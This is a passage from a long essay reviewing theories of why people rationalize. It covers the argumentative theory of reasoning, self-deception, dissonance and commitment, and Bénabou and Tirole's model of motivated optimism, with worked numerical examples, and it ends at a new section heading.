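Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" more narrowly than Cushman does. They count an inference as reasoning only when the person also has in mind a reason for the conclusion, which excludes the unconscious inferences behind most beliefs. Someone who plans a route through town by picturing the streets is reasoning in Cushman's sense but not in theirs. Reasoning can have several functions, but Mercier and Sperber argue that its main one is persuading others and judging arguments, because it is best suited to those tasks. Similarly, people can run on their feet, but the flat-footed human stance suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is the main function of feet.

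Mercier and Sperber start from the premise that people keep communicating only if both speakers and listeners gain by it. But a speaker can often gain by misleading her listeners, so listeners need "epistemic vigilance". They keep track of who is competent and well-meaning, and they check whether what they hear fits with what they already believe.

Vigilant listeners also reject true and useful information when they don't trust the speaker enough. Suppose a hiker tells her companion that the ford ahead is too deep to cross, and he doubts that she knows. She can remind him that it rained all night and that the last stream came up to their knees. He accepts both points and sees that they make a deep ford more likely, so he doesn't have to take her word for it. She persuades him, and he learns something he would otherwise have refused to believe. Mercier and Sperber think such exchanges led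 to a kind of arms race, in which listeners became better at checking claims, speakers had to produce better arguments, and listeners then had to become better at judging them.

### Biased when speaking, demanding when listening

A speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for her own view and has little use for arguments against it, except to prepare for objections. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to look mostly for reasons that support what they already believe and for faults in views they don't hold. Psychologists usually call this confirmation bias and treat it as a defect. Mercier and Sperber, who came to prefer the name myside bias, think an ability that evolved for persuasion should work this way.

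They also expect speakers to be lazy. People who argue usually offer the first halfway decent argument that comes to mind, since they can easily try another if the listener objects. Dana, for example, readily replaces one excuse with another. This laziness counts against a suggestion by some of Mercier and Sperber's commentators that people argue to display their intelligence, because someone showing off would wait until they had an impressive argument.

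A listener who wants to be well informed has no reason to protect a speaker's claim, so the theory predicts that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

Not every failure to look for contrary evidence is a bias of this kind. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks for them there and doesn't check his other pockets in case he is wrong, simply because he trusts his memory. Kunda suggested that motivated reasoning itself might be nothing more than an ordinary habit of looking for confirming instances. If it were, people should be about as bad at finding fault with other people's hypotheses as with their own. According to the studies that Mercier and Sperber review, they are much better at finding fault with other people's. This also makes it unlikely that people overlook their own mistakes merely because counterexamples are too hard to think of.

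Much motivated reasoning happens when people are alone, and Mercier and Sperber treat this solitary reasoning as preparation for argument. A person who holds a contentious opinion can expect a challenge, so she looks for arguments in advance, and if she can't find any, she may retreat to a position that is easier to defend. Kunda thinks people try to satisfy a dispassionate observer. On the argumentative theory, this observer stands in for real people they may have to face later.

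A group of biased reasoners can still reach the truth if its members disagree, want the right answer and respond to good arguments. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10 percent of people working alone solve a well-known logic puzzle, compared with about 80 percent of those working in groups. But when everyone agrees from the start, each person adds reasons for the shared opinion and nobody tests them, so the group tends to become more extreme. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) makes the same point and suggests that language models may be most useful for helping people argue with one another, rather than for challenging people directly.

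The theory is harder to test than these predictions suggest. Mercier and Sperber predict that genuine myside bias occurs only when people argue, but they also count people who think alone as preparing to argue. They predict that people judge arguments fairly, yet supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated studies lower when the results contradicted their views, even though the methods were nearly identical. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people already had an opinion and were producing counterarguments rather than evaluating the studies. That may be true, but a defender who can use both explanations can account for bias almost anywhere. The theory would be harder to defend if people could easily set the bias aside when they chose to, or if groups whose members disagreed did no better than individuals.

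### Whether it pays to spread one's own beliefs

The philosopher Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, accepts that people gain from influencing what others think, but objects that myside bias is a poor tool for doing so. The bias makes a person good at spreading whatever she already believes, but she may not benefit from others believing it. For example, if she convinces her neighbours that nutritious food can be found in a certain place, they might help produce more of it, or she might end up with less. Without a general argument that people benefit from sharing their views, he sees no reason why natural selection would have favoured the bias.

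He then considers who has better evidence. If a speaker and her listener disagree about tomorrow's weather despite having the same evidence, either could have misjudged it, so she gains nothing on average by winning. If she has extra evidence and knows it, she can simply share it. If she has extra evidence without knowing it, arguing might bring it to light, but if she always pressed her view, she would press it just as hard when her evidence was worse.

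Mercier read a draft and replied to this last point. He suggested that speakers and listeners do best to start by assuming their own beliefs are true, then let the listeners' objective judgment sort true beliefs from false ones. Dogramaci asks why this would work better than deferring more readily to someone who disagrees.

The argumentative theory can explain more here than he allows. If people reach most of their beliefs by unconscious inference, they must often have evidence that they can't immediately state, and they may find it by searching for supporting reasons. The hiker may know only that the ford looks wrong until her companion's doubts make her think of the rain. But this doesn't explain why she should overlook the evidence against her.

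*The Enigma of Reason* suggests another benefit, which Dogramaci also examines. Suppose two engineers, Ella and Dick, want to build the best bridge they can. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. They could each research the merits and faults of both designs, then average their ratings. Alternatively, Ella could research the merits of the suspension bridge and the faults of the cantilever while Dick does the opposite, and they could then debate. Judging an argument is easier than finding one, so they could review both designs thoroughly while each doing half the searching.

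Dogramaci doubts that the bridge example is typical. The considerations in designing a bridge are unusually hard to think of. The reasons for and against most everyday choices are easier to think of, and when people miss them, myside bias is usually to blame. He finds the division of labour more plausible in mathematics, where someone who spends years trying to prove a conjecture may discover useful intermediate results that she would have missed by splitting her attention, but he doubts that much ordinary reasoning is like this.

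Mercier and Sperber insist that reasoning evolved because it served individuals, not for the good of the group. In the bridge example, Ella benefits from arguing only for the suspension bridge, because Dick is already making the case for the cantilever and she would mostly duplicate his work by looking for its merits herself. But she benefits only if Dick disagrees with her. If they both preferred the suspension bridge, neither would look for its faults, and each would be better off with a more even-handed partner. The benefit to individuals therefore depends on how often people could expect someone to disagree with them. Mercier and Sperber point out that anthropologists have repeatedly seen people argue in small-scale societies, though they concede that archaeology can hardly show whether early humans did.

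Dogramaci finally asks why people would have evolved to reason well in company and badly alone, when early hunter-gatherers must often have benefited from thinking problems through by themselves. In 2011, Mercier and Sperber accepted that solitary reasoning may have brought some benefit, but denied that this was the main function of reasoning. Their evidence is that people thinking alone often argue with themselves. Reasoning doesn't require this back-and-forth, since computer programs written to reason typically work without it. Their account helps explain why solitary thought takes this form, but not why natural selection left it so biased.

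### Believing one's own case

Dogramaci's objection depends on a gap between what a person believes and what she would benefit from having others believe. The gap would be narrower if people tended to believe whatever they had most reason to persuade others of. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a mechanism for this in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception, and it may then favour deceivers that are unaware of their own motives and so can't give them away.

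Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, develop the idea for people. They argue that someone who believes her own story has several advantages over a liar:

- She does not show the signs that give liars away.
- She is spared the mental effort of lying.
- If others discover that the story is false, they may punish her less.
- If the story flatters her, she appears more confident, which brings social benefits of its own.

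The signs of lying come largely from the effort it takes. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, people who have not rehearsed a lie have to think too hard, so they blink and gesture less, pause for longer and speak in a higher voice. A person who believes what she is saying avoids the effort of suppressing the truth. To explain how someone can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers point to divisions within the mind, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories or between automatic and controlled processes.

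The two social theories therefore give self-belief different roles. Von Hippel and Trivers think people rationalize in order to convince themselves. Mercier and Sperber think people look for reasons so that they can answer others, and that any change in their own opinion is an indirect effect. The argumentative theory can explain why the gambler has a good story ready about her horse, but it has more difficulty explaining why she believes it.

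The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, accepts Trivers's argument where there is an audience to deceive, but not where people supposedly deceive themselves for some private benefit, such as motivation. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and is worth the risk. A person who acts only when she thinks her chances are above 50 percent would take the risk if she deceived herself into believing they were 70 percent. She would also take it if she estimated her chances correctly and acted whenever they were above 30 percent, and the correct estimate would let her make her other decisions well.

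He compares the alternative to tampering with a thermometer. Someone who always dresses too warmly could set her thermometer to read 5 degrees Fahrenheit too high. She would then choose lighter clothes, but she would also leave her potted plants outside when the thermometer read 35 and the temperature was 30. She would do better to change her rule about when to put on a sweater, because that would affect only one kind of decision, while a false belief affects every decision that depends on it.

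An audience matters because it may detect the gap between what a person believes and what she claims. Even with an audience, Pinker argues, self-deception in the strict sense requires two versions of the facts, a false one to present to others and an accurate one that keeps her in touch with reality. D'Cruz's scientist, who starts listening to her critics when her job is at risk, seems to have something like both. Many examples in the psychological literature involve only an inflated belief. Pinker would call these errors or biases, since nothing shows that the person also holds an accurate one.

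*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when successful ones leave more copies. The players reason through a limited number of steps about what others will do, and a noise parameter controls how far their reasoning departs from the unbiased version. Selection can favour a positive bias when players interact in sequence and stand to gain a lot later on. The surviving strategies also produce behaviour that matches earlier experiments. This shows that a bias can spread, but Pinker's objection remains, because selection acts on players' moves, and a player with accurate beliefs could make the same moves by following a more trusting rule.

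Von Hippel and Trivers still have to explain why people could not have become better actors instead of believing their own claims. Belief helps most when a person can't rehearse because she doesn't know what questions she will face, or when she has to keep up the story for years among people who know her well. Someone who needs a single excuse for a stranger gains much less. A false belief also does the most harm when many other decisions depend on it. The theory therefore applies best to beliefs that people often have to defend and rarely have to act on, such as a high opinion of their own character. A study of teenage boys described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* fits this reading. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular over time, but overconfidence about intelligence did not have the same effect.

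### Reasons as commitments

In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber add a second function, which Dogramaci calls justificatory. People use arguments, like the hiker's about the ford, to change what others believe about the world, but they use justifications to change what others think of them. By giving reasons for what they have done, they present themselves as acting on acceptable motives and let others know what to expect of them. The reasons need not be the real causes of their behaviour. Mercier and Sperber think that people choose reasons mostly for their value as justifications and have little insight into why they acted.

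Dogramaci can't see how hearing people's reasons would help anyone decide whom to trust if those reasons are usually not their real ones. He thinks that saying people give reasons to manage their reputations leaves the evolutionary benefit unexplained, just as saying they sleep to rest does.

Altay and Mercier's (2020) commentary on Cushman, *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, offers something close to an answer. When a person explains what she did, she tells her listeners that she shares their values, that these values led her to act, and that she will go on following them. Even if she is wrong about why she acted, the explanation can be informative as a kind of promise. Listeners can hold her to it, and she will lose their trust if she breaks it. Suppose Dana tells a friend that anyone who handles money carelessly deserves to lose it. This may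 be a poor account of why she kept the $19, but the friend will remember it and can hold Dana to the same standard when she miscounts her own change.

Cushman's theory explains more easily than a purely social one why rationalizations guide later behaviour. If rationalizations were meant only for an audience, a person could forget them once the audience left. Altay and Mercier answer that a reason nobody had to stick to would be useless to listeners. People follow their stated reasons because ignoring them would damage their reputation, just as doing something they have condemned in others does.

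Altay and Mercier's account explains why Dana would act consistently with her excuse, but not why she would believe it, since people often keep promises they regret making. Commitment may make belief convenient, because someone who believes her stated reason doesn't have to remember to act on it and can defend it without the effort of lying. To explain why she believes it, their account probably has to draw on von Hippel and Trivers's.

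Rationalizations can also benefit listeners. Two contributors to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggested that comforting rationalizations harm a person's partner, roommate or subordinates. Mercier replied that rationalizations also benefit others, because they show some motivation to please. In his reply to his commentators, Cushman adds that reasons are easier to adapt than instructions. A listener with a peanut allergy might become ill if a friend only said "Eat these cookies", but if she adds that she loves the peanuts in them, he knows not to eat them.

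### Where the two accounts conflict

Cushman thinks that persuasion and reputation probably explain part of why people rationalize, and that his own theory explains another part. Altay and Mercier argue that these accounts are harder to combine than that, because the accounts make different predictions.

| Question | If rationalizing evolved to improve decisions | If it evolved to manage reputation |
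|---|---|---|
| When do people rationalize? | About as much in private as in public | More when others are watching |
| Which reasons do they give? | Ones that would help them decide well | Ones that their audience will accept |
| Are the resulting beliefs accurate? | As a rule, yes | Not necessarily, if false ones are socially useful |
| Which attitudes change? | Both the ones people can state and the ones they can't | Mainly the ones they can state and share |
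| What happens to later choices? | They get better | They become easier to justify, and sometimes worse |
| Which species rationalize? | Probably others besides humans | Only humans |

Altay and Mercier think that every line of evidence favours the reputation account. For example, when experimenters asked people to justify their choices, participants in Hong Kong became more likely to pick a compromise and participants in the United States became less likely to. Each group moved towards what its own culture approves of. People trying to extract useful information from their instincts would have no obvious reason to do this.

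Some other predictions separate the accounts less well. Altay and Mercier argue that a mechanism for improving decisions should change both kinds of attitude, since both affect what people do. But in Cushman's theory, the woman who recoils from a snake already has the right instinct, and only her stated belief needs to change.

Inaccurate beliefs don't settle the matter either. Cushman points out that experimenters usually trick people into acting at random or badly, so any lesson they draw from their behaviour is bound to be false. Studying what people conclude from good habits and sound instincts would be more informative. The last line of the table is harder for Altay and Mercier to explain, because Cushman cites evidence that other primates also come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. They could reply that this is a simpler process than inventing reasons,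 but then they would need a separate explanation for it, and the same process might account for some of what people do.

If being watched changed how people rationalize, that would show that reputation matters, which Cushman already accepts. To show that serving reputation is the main function of rationalization, researchers would also have to find that people gain little or nothing from rationalizing when they expect no audience.

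### Groups that reward justifications

People can get their justifications from others. Cushman's reply gives the example of a political leader caught in an apparently corrupt act. Her supporters want to keep believing in her, so they will welcome anyone who can offer an innocent explanation.

In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams describes a market for justifications. He starts from Kunda's point that people need a justification before they can believe what they want. The market arises when many people want to believe the same thing. Commentators, intellectuals and ordinary members of the group compete to supply justifications, and the group rewards them with money, attention and status. Williams's main example is political media.

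His account gives one answer to Dogramaci's question about what a speaker gains by arguing for views she already holds. In such a market, her listeners already agree with her and are grateful for the help, so she can gain without converting them or benefiting from what they do next. This arrangement also removes the safeguard Mercier and Sperber rely on, which is that listeners who want to be well informed will look for weak points in an argument. Listeners who want reassurance have much less reason to look for them, so the justifications that succeed may be the ones that flatter the group most. The account applies best to political and religious beliefs that many people share, and it does little to explain Dana's excuses, which interest nobody else.

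Loyalty to a group might also bias people's reasoning, even when they have no need to persuade or please anyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models deliberation as a chain in which each step builds on the steps before it. When a situation brings one of a person's identities to mind, such as membership of a political party, the norms of that identity influence the first step, and so all the later ones. The longer the person deliberates, the more biased they can become. Mercier and Sperber also expect deliberation to increase bias, but because people are collecting arguments to use on others. The two theories should make different predictions about someone who has a strong political identity and is sure that she will never have to defend her opinion. Her bias should stay about as strong if it comes from her identity, but weaken if it comes from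 preparing to argue.

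## How rationalization could keep agents to their plans

Rationalizing might benefit even a person who never has to explain herself to anyone, if it helped her carry out her decisions. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones think this is its main function. In their commentary on Cushman, they argue that a person with a strong commitment acts more effectively if she changes the thoughts that conflict with it.

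### From conflicting thoughts to action

*An Action-Based Model of Cognitive-Dissonance Processes* (Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Levy, 2015) assumes that thoughts push people to act in particular ways. It gives the example of a woman who has just made the difficult decision to take up yoga. Thinking about flexibility and lower stress draws her towards the class, while thinking about the fee and her sore muscles draws her away. She still has both sets of thoughts after deciding, so she is inclined to do two incompatible things. This conflict causes discomfort, which alerts her that something is getting in the way of action. She relieves the discomfort by dwelling on the benefits and making light of the drawbacks, which makes her more likely to go to the class and to keep going.

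Festinger had a formula for the amount of dissonance a person feels:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

The formula treats as fixed the thought she would find hardest to give up, which is often about something she has already done. *D* is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with it and *C* the sum of those that support it, each weighted by its importance. Suppose the benefits of yoga start with a total weight of 6 and the drawbacks with 4, which gives a dissonance of 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. If she decides that stress matters more than she had thought and soreness less, the weights might become 8 and 2, and her dissonance falls to 0.2. In Festinger's theory, she wants to reduce dissonance because it feels bad. The action-based model adds that people would have evolved to want this because it helps them act on their decisions. When her reasons not to go carry less weight, she is more likely to get to the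 class.

The Harmon-Joneses think a person can get this benefit even from a false belief, as long as it stops her from wavering. They say it is often best to commit fully to a decision even if the alternative was "slightly" better. In Cushman's theory, by contrast, the woman who recoils from a snake gains because snakes really are dangerous.

When two options are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and going back and forth between them may do more. But when one is much worse, a person who has talked herself into it would have been better off wavering. The discomfort must therefore sometimes lead people to check the facts and sometimes to stop checking, and the model leaves it largely unclear how they tell which to do.

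The gambler also fits this account poorly. Once she has placed her bet, she has nothing left to carry out, so confidence in the horse can't help her follow through. The Harmon-Joneses could answer that a process that usually helps people follow through also operates when there is nothing to follow through on. That is plausible, but it would make the gambler's new belief a by-product of that process.

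### Deciding and carrying out

If rationalization exists to help people act on decisions, it should occur mostly after they have decided. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer had already distinguished between how people think before and after a decision. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, divide the pursuit of a goal into four phases: weighing the options, planning how to act, acting, and evaluating the result. People weighing their options need accurate information about what is desirable and feasible, so being open-minded helps them. Once they have decided, information that threatens the decision is a distraction, and they become more closed-minded.

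Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, used this distinction to explain how people with overly positive beliefs can still learn from bad news. Shelley Taylor had argued that mentally healthy people have a mildly inflated view of their own qualities, their control over events and their future. The paper proposed that they are fairly realistic when they choose their goals and become more optimistic when they pursue them.

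An earlier experiment by Gollwitzer and Kinney suggested this answer. Some participants considered the pros and cons of a major change in their lives, and others planned when, where and how to carry out a decision they had already made. Everyone then tried to turn on a light by pressing or not pressing a button, although the light came on regardless of what they did. When it came on often, the planners concluded that they were controlling it, but those who had deliberated did not. Taylor and Gollwitzer found that, compared with planners, people who had just deliberated were also in a worse mood, rated themselves less favourably, and thought misfortunes such as divorce or a car accident were more likely to happen to them.

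The planners had been thinking about their own projects, which had nothing to do with the light, so their optimism spread to matters where it could not help them finish anything. Whether this does harm depends on the task. In an experiment that Keller and colleagues describe, participants earned money by pumping up a balloon but lost what it was worth if it burst. Those who had been deliberating stopped pumping too early, so the planners' boldness earned them more money, though it would have lost them money if the balloons had been weaker.

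The phases may also be less distinct than the theory requires. Simon and Holyoak found that people's views of their options shift towards the emerging favourite while they are still deciding. If that is typical, people are already biased during the phase that is supposed to be realistic. *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* combines research on the conflict people feel before a decision with research on the conflict they feel afterwards. Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately.

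### Why plans should resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more general argument for sticking to decisions. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) asks why people form plans at all instead of deciding what to do as each situation arises. Bratman answers that people may not have time to deliberate when they need to act, and that they have to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own later activities. Plans can't help with either problem if people keep reconsidering them.

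Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than she expected. She could reconsider, but if she has arranged dinner nearby and a lift home, she would also have to work out how those fit with the concert. According to Bratman, she should reconsider only if doing so would change her mind and the improvement would be worth the trouble.

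She can't work this out every time something changes, because that would use up the time she is trying to save. Bratman thinks people rely on habits instead, and that a habit of leaving plans alone is reasonable if it serves them well in the long run. It can therefore be reasonable for her to see the play even though she would have chosen the concert if she had stopped to think.

This supports the Harmon-Joneses' claim that wavering is harmful, but not their claim that changing one's beliefs is the solution. Bratman's theatregoer can stay in her seat while suspecting that the concert would have been better. She also has to change course when it becomes obvious that she would gain by doing so, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment. If she has persuaded herself that the concert would have been dreadful, she may never notice that she would gain by changing course.

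### When optimism makes up for impatience

Distorted beliefs would have a clearer use for someone who makes good plans and then can't bring herself to carry them out. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002) analyse such a person in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*. She is present-biased, meaning that she gives extra weight to what happens now over anything that happens later.

Suppose a student can finish a project this month with 6 units of effort. The project has a 0.8 chance of success, and success would later bring her a benefit worth 10 on the same scale. She multiplies all future effort and benefits by 0.7. Last month, both the effort and the benefit were in the future, so the discount shrank them by the same proportion and did not affect the comparison. The expected benefit, 0.8 × 10 = 8, was greater than the effort of 6, so she planned to finish. This month the effort is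 immediate, so she discounts only the benefit. It now seems worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is less than 6, and she quits.

If she believed that her chance of success was 0.9, finishing would seem worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and she would go ahead. But the same belief would also lead her to finish a project that she ought to drop, such as one with only a 0.5 chance of success.

| True chance of success | Average gain from finishing, judged beforehand | What she does with an accurate belief | What she does if she believes 0.9 | Effect of the false belief |
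|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Quits (5.6 against 6) | Finishes (6.3 against 6) | Gains 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Quits (3.5 against 6) | Finishes (6.3 against 6) | Loses 1 |

In general, she plans to finish a project when its chance of success is above 6/10, or 0.6, but actually finishes only when she believes the chance is above 6/(0.7 × 10), or about 0.86. Optimism can help her when the true chance is between those two figures, but can only hurt her when it is below 0.6. If she believed every project had a 0.9 chance of success, and all her projects were like the two in the table, this optimism would help her on balance as long as more than a third of them were of the better kind.

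The gain of 2 also depends on whose preferences count. By the student's preferences this month, finishing the better project is worth 5.6 but takes 6 in effort, so the false belief leads her to take a small loss. Bénabou and Tirole use the earlier self's preferences because that self wants the plan carried out and has a reason to keep up the later self's confidence.

Sometimes she can protect her motivation without believing anything false. Suppose she knows only that her chance of success is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.95. The average is 0.875, which is just high enough for her to finish, with an expected gain of 2.75. If she asks her supervisor which figure is right and the answer is 0.95, she finishes and gains 3.5. If the answer is 0.8, she quits and gains nothing. Asking therefore gains her only 1.75 on average, so she does better not to ask. Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning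 to explain why people sometimes drink or prepare badly before a test, since they then learn little about their ability from a bad result.

### How to fool oneself without reasoning badly

People often can't avoid bad news, so Bénabou and Tirole also consider what happens if people can forget some of it. A researcher might avoid rereading a harsh review, for example, or look for reasons to think that the reviewer misunderstood her. But a person who does this regularly will probably realize it. When nothing discouraging comes to mind, she has to ask whether there was no bad news or whether she has forgotten it.

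Suppose that half the time the student receives bad news, which means that her chance of success is 0.8, and that otherwise it is 0.95. She forgets half of the bad news she receives, and knows that she does. If she can't recall any, the probability that there was none is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

and her estimate of her chance of success is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.9. A student whose real chance is 0.8 can thus come to believe the helpful figure of 0.9 while drawing the correct conclusion from what she remembers.

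The student who really had no bad news can lose out, because she also puts her chance of success at 0.9 when it is 0.95. If finishing took 6.5 units of effort instead of 6, it would still seem worthwhile to her if she trusted her memory, because 0.7 × 9.5 is 6.65. Because she doesn't trust it, finishing seems worth only 6.3, so she stops and misses an average gain of 3. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything, so that she can't tell when she has really done well.

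They also show that a habit of denial can sustain itself even when the person would have been better off with honesty. A person who usually faces bad news has good reason to trust a record that shows none, so hiding something from herself might make her badly overconfident, and she does better to stay honest. A person who usually hides bad news puts little trust in such a record, so hiding one more thing carries less risk of overconfidence, and she keeps doing it. The same person could settle into either pattern.

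Confidence does not always increase effort. A student who needs only a pass may study less if she thinks she is brilliant, so a lower opinion of her ability would make her work harder. If rationalization exists to keep people working, they should play down their abilities in such cases, and Bénabou and Tirole point out that people sometimes do. This prediction is more demanding than the general one that people like to think well of themselves.

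The economist Jonathan Parker helped develop a rival theory in which people are optimistic because they enjoy looking forward to good things, even though their optimism makes them act less efficiently. The theory predicts the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. Such optimism could easily delay a project, since someone who thinks her thesis needs only another week has little reason to work on it today.

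### Protecting the will to carry on

The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn, in another commentary on Cushman, thinks rationalization protects motivation in general, not just the motivation to finish a particular task. He builds on the idea that people need to believe they are good, competent and stable. An accurate view of their failings might leave them depressed and unwilling to try. Dissonance is a sign that some evidence threatens their positive self-image, and rationalizing removes the threat. He calls this process part of a "psychological immune system".

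He draws much of his evidence from people who eat meat but dislike the thought of animals suffering. In one study, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Eating jerky provides no evidence about the minds of cows, so it is hard to see what useful information they could have extracted from their behaviour. In another study, men who watched a video about animal suffering in meat production became more committed to eating meat.

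These studies show people defending themselves, but not that anyone would have lost the will to carry on without the defence. Quilty-Dunn also notes that healthy people overestimate their control over events more often than depressed people do. He offers this only as tentative support, and the finding leaves open whether losing the illusion of control causes depression or results from it.

Another of Quilty-Dunn's examples is awkward for his account. People who had chosen to give someone electric shocks came to like that person less, which made the shocks easier to live with. They did not do this if their self-esteem had just been lowered. Quilty-Dunn can explain why, since people who already think badly of themselves feel no contradiction when they behave badly. But if the function of rationalization is to prevent despair, the people with lowered self-esteem needed it most, and they did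 not rationalize.

The value of staying motivated also depends on what people are motivated to do. By Quilty-Dunn's own account, meat eaters who could not rationalize would have to change their diet or admit that they were morally compromised. Rationalizing spares them the admission, but it also removes a reason to change and so protects their motivation to keep eating meat.

### Being easy to predict

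Consistency may also be useful to other people. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle, commenting on Cushman, observe that people have competing desires, fears and expectations, so their behaviour can be confusing to others. Someone who reduces these to a few clear aims may be more attractive as a partner and find it easier to recruit others to joint plans. Neil Levy adds that people who can predict each other work together better, because they don't get in each other's way or do the same job twice.

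Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, think this benefit is probably more important than having true beliefs. They cite experiments in which making beliefs more consistent seems to have made them less accurate. When an argument changed people's minds about whether the death penalty was morally defensible, they also changed their minds about whether it deterred crime. In an experiment of their own, participants thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical.

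Participants in these experiments brought their factual beliefs into line with their moral ones. The experiments did not test whether this made their behaviour easier to predict, or whether anyone would prefer them as partners. Stanford and colleagues infer both effects from the wider theory that people evolved to choose reliable partners. Their proposal can apply even when nobody hears the reasons, which is an advantage over Altay and Mercier's idea that stated reasons work as promises.

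Bratman describes how people can get the same benefit without changing their beliefs. If two people have agreed to meet for lunch, each will go to more trouble to be there if she knows that the other doesn't drop plans lightly. Similarly, someone starting to write a book can justify the early sacrifices more easily if she knows that she won't use every setback as an excuse to reconsider. In both cases, the partner or later self only needs to stick to the plan, and doesn't need an inflated view of how good the lunch or the book will be.

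### Why not resolve, or an outside commitment?

The same objection applies to most of the benefits described so far. Pinker argued that a person who is too cautious should change her rule for taking risks and leave her beliefs alone. The student could adopt the rule of finishing any project whose chance of success is above 0.6. She would then finish the project with a 0.8 chance and drop the one with a 0.5 chance, whereas the false belief makes her finish both.

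But she has to follow the rule at the moment when she would prefer to break it, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do that. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a mild toxin the following afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. Edward McClennen thinks a rational person would adopt a policy of sticking to such intentions, and so would drink. Bratman disagrees, because by then she can see that drinking would only make her ill, and he doesn't think a reflective person can reasonably ignore that.

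If McClennen is right, resolve alone can keep the student to her plan. But it may not be enough if Bratman is right, because once she stops to think, finishing will not seem worthwhile, at least if her impatience counts as a legitimate preference. A false belief about her chances avoids this problem by making finishing seem worthwhile. Bratman suggests that people designing an artificial planner could avoid it by working out which policy for reconsidering plans does best in the long run and building that policy in. A machine might therefore be given McClennen's kind of resolve without any false beliefs.

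People also have practical ways to strengthen their resolve. Keller and colleagues review research on if-then plans, in which a person decides in advance what to do in a particular situation. For example, a student might plan to move on to the next test problem as soon as she has solved one. When the situation arises, she notices it faster and responds more or less automatically. Such plans have helped people reach many kinds of goals, without requiring them to think a goal is better than it is.

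She could also arrange a penalty for quitting by giving a friend a deposit, worth 0.5 to her, that she loses if she quits. Finishing the better project looks only 0.4 worse than quitting, so the deposit keeps her going. Finishing the worse one looks 2.5 worse, so she quits and loses 0.5, which is half what she would have lost by holding the false belief.

Both methods need some foresight, and the deposit also needs a trustworthy friend and a clear test of whether she has quit. Dissonance requires no preparation, which may be why people would have evolved to depend on it. But this makes distorted belief a second-best solution, useful to impatient people who have no better way to bind themselves. Natural selection could instead have made people less impatient, but Bénabou and Tirole's model takes the impatience as given.

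### Projects that are failing

The most serious difficulty is that a process that protects commitments will also protect bad ones. When a project starts to fail, the evidence of failure conflicts with carrying on, so according to the action-based model, people should find it unpleasant and be motivated to play it down. They may then put in more time and money, which gives them still more to justify, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

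Levy's cult members, who became more devoted after the world failed to end, are an extreme case. D'Cruz's scientist, who dismisses her critics as unable to grasp her ideas, is a more ordinary one. Her belief stops her from wavering when she should. Bénabou and Tirole quote a review of research on self-esteem, which found that people with high self-esteem are more likely to persevere after an initial failure but may also show "nonproductive persistence" at problems that can't be solved.

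Escalation increases the student's loss in the earlier example. Suppose the worse project requires the same effort three times, at the same poor odds each time, and her belief stays at 0.9 throughout. She now loses 3 on it instead of 1. For her optimism to benefit her on average, more than three fifths of her projects would have to be good ones, up from one third. The longer a person holds a false belief despite bad results, the better they have to be at choosing projects.

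Defenders can reply that people do eventually give up. In Gollwitzer's scheme, people evaluate their progress after they have acted, and they may decide that continuing is futile. Even D'Cruz's scientist may listen once her job is at stake, if she only half believes her own story. If optimism faded whenever people evaluated their progress, they could benefit from confidence and still correct the mistakes it led to.

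But that defends only temporary confidence, and rationalization often leaves people with new beliefs. A student who has forgotten her supervisor's criticism can't consider it when she evaluates her work, however open-minded she has become. If-then plans do better here, since Keller and colleagues report that they also help people abandon failing courses of action. The student could decide at the outset that if two reviewers find the same flaw, she will stop and ask someone else whether to continue. To show that distorted belief is good for commitment, its defenders would need evidence that people who rationalize finish more of the projects worth finishing, and that this outweighs what they lose on the rest.

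## Laboratory experiments on whether choices change preferences

All three proposals depend on people changing their minds to fit what they have done. If people seldom do this, or change their minds only slightly, an adaptive account has little to explain. Psychologists have tested this mostly by asking people to choose between things they like about equally or to argue for a position they oppose. More recently, some have misled people about what they chose.

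### Choosing between things one likes equally

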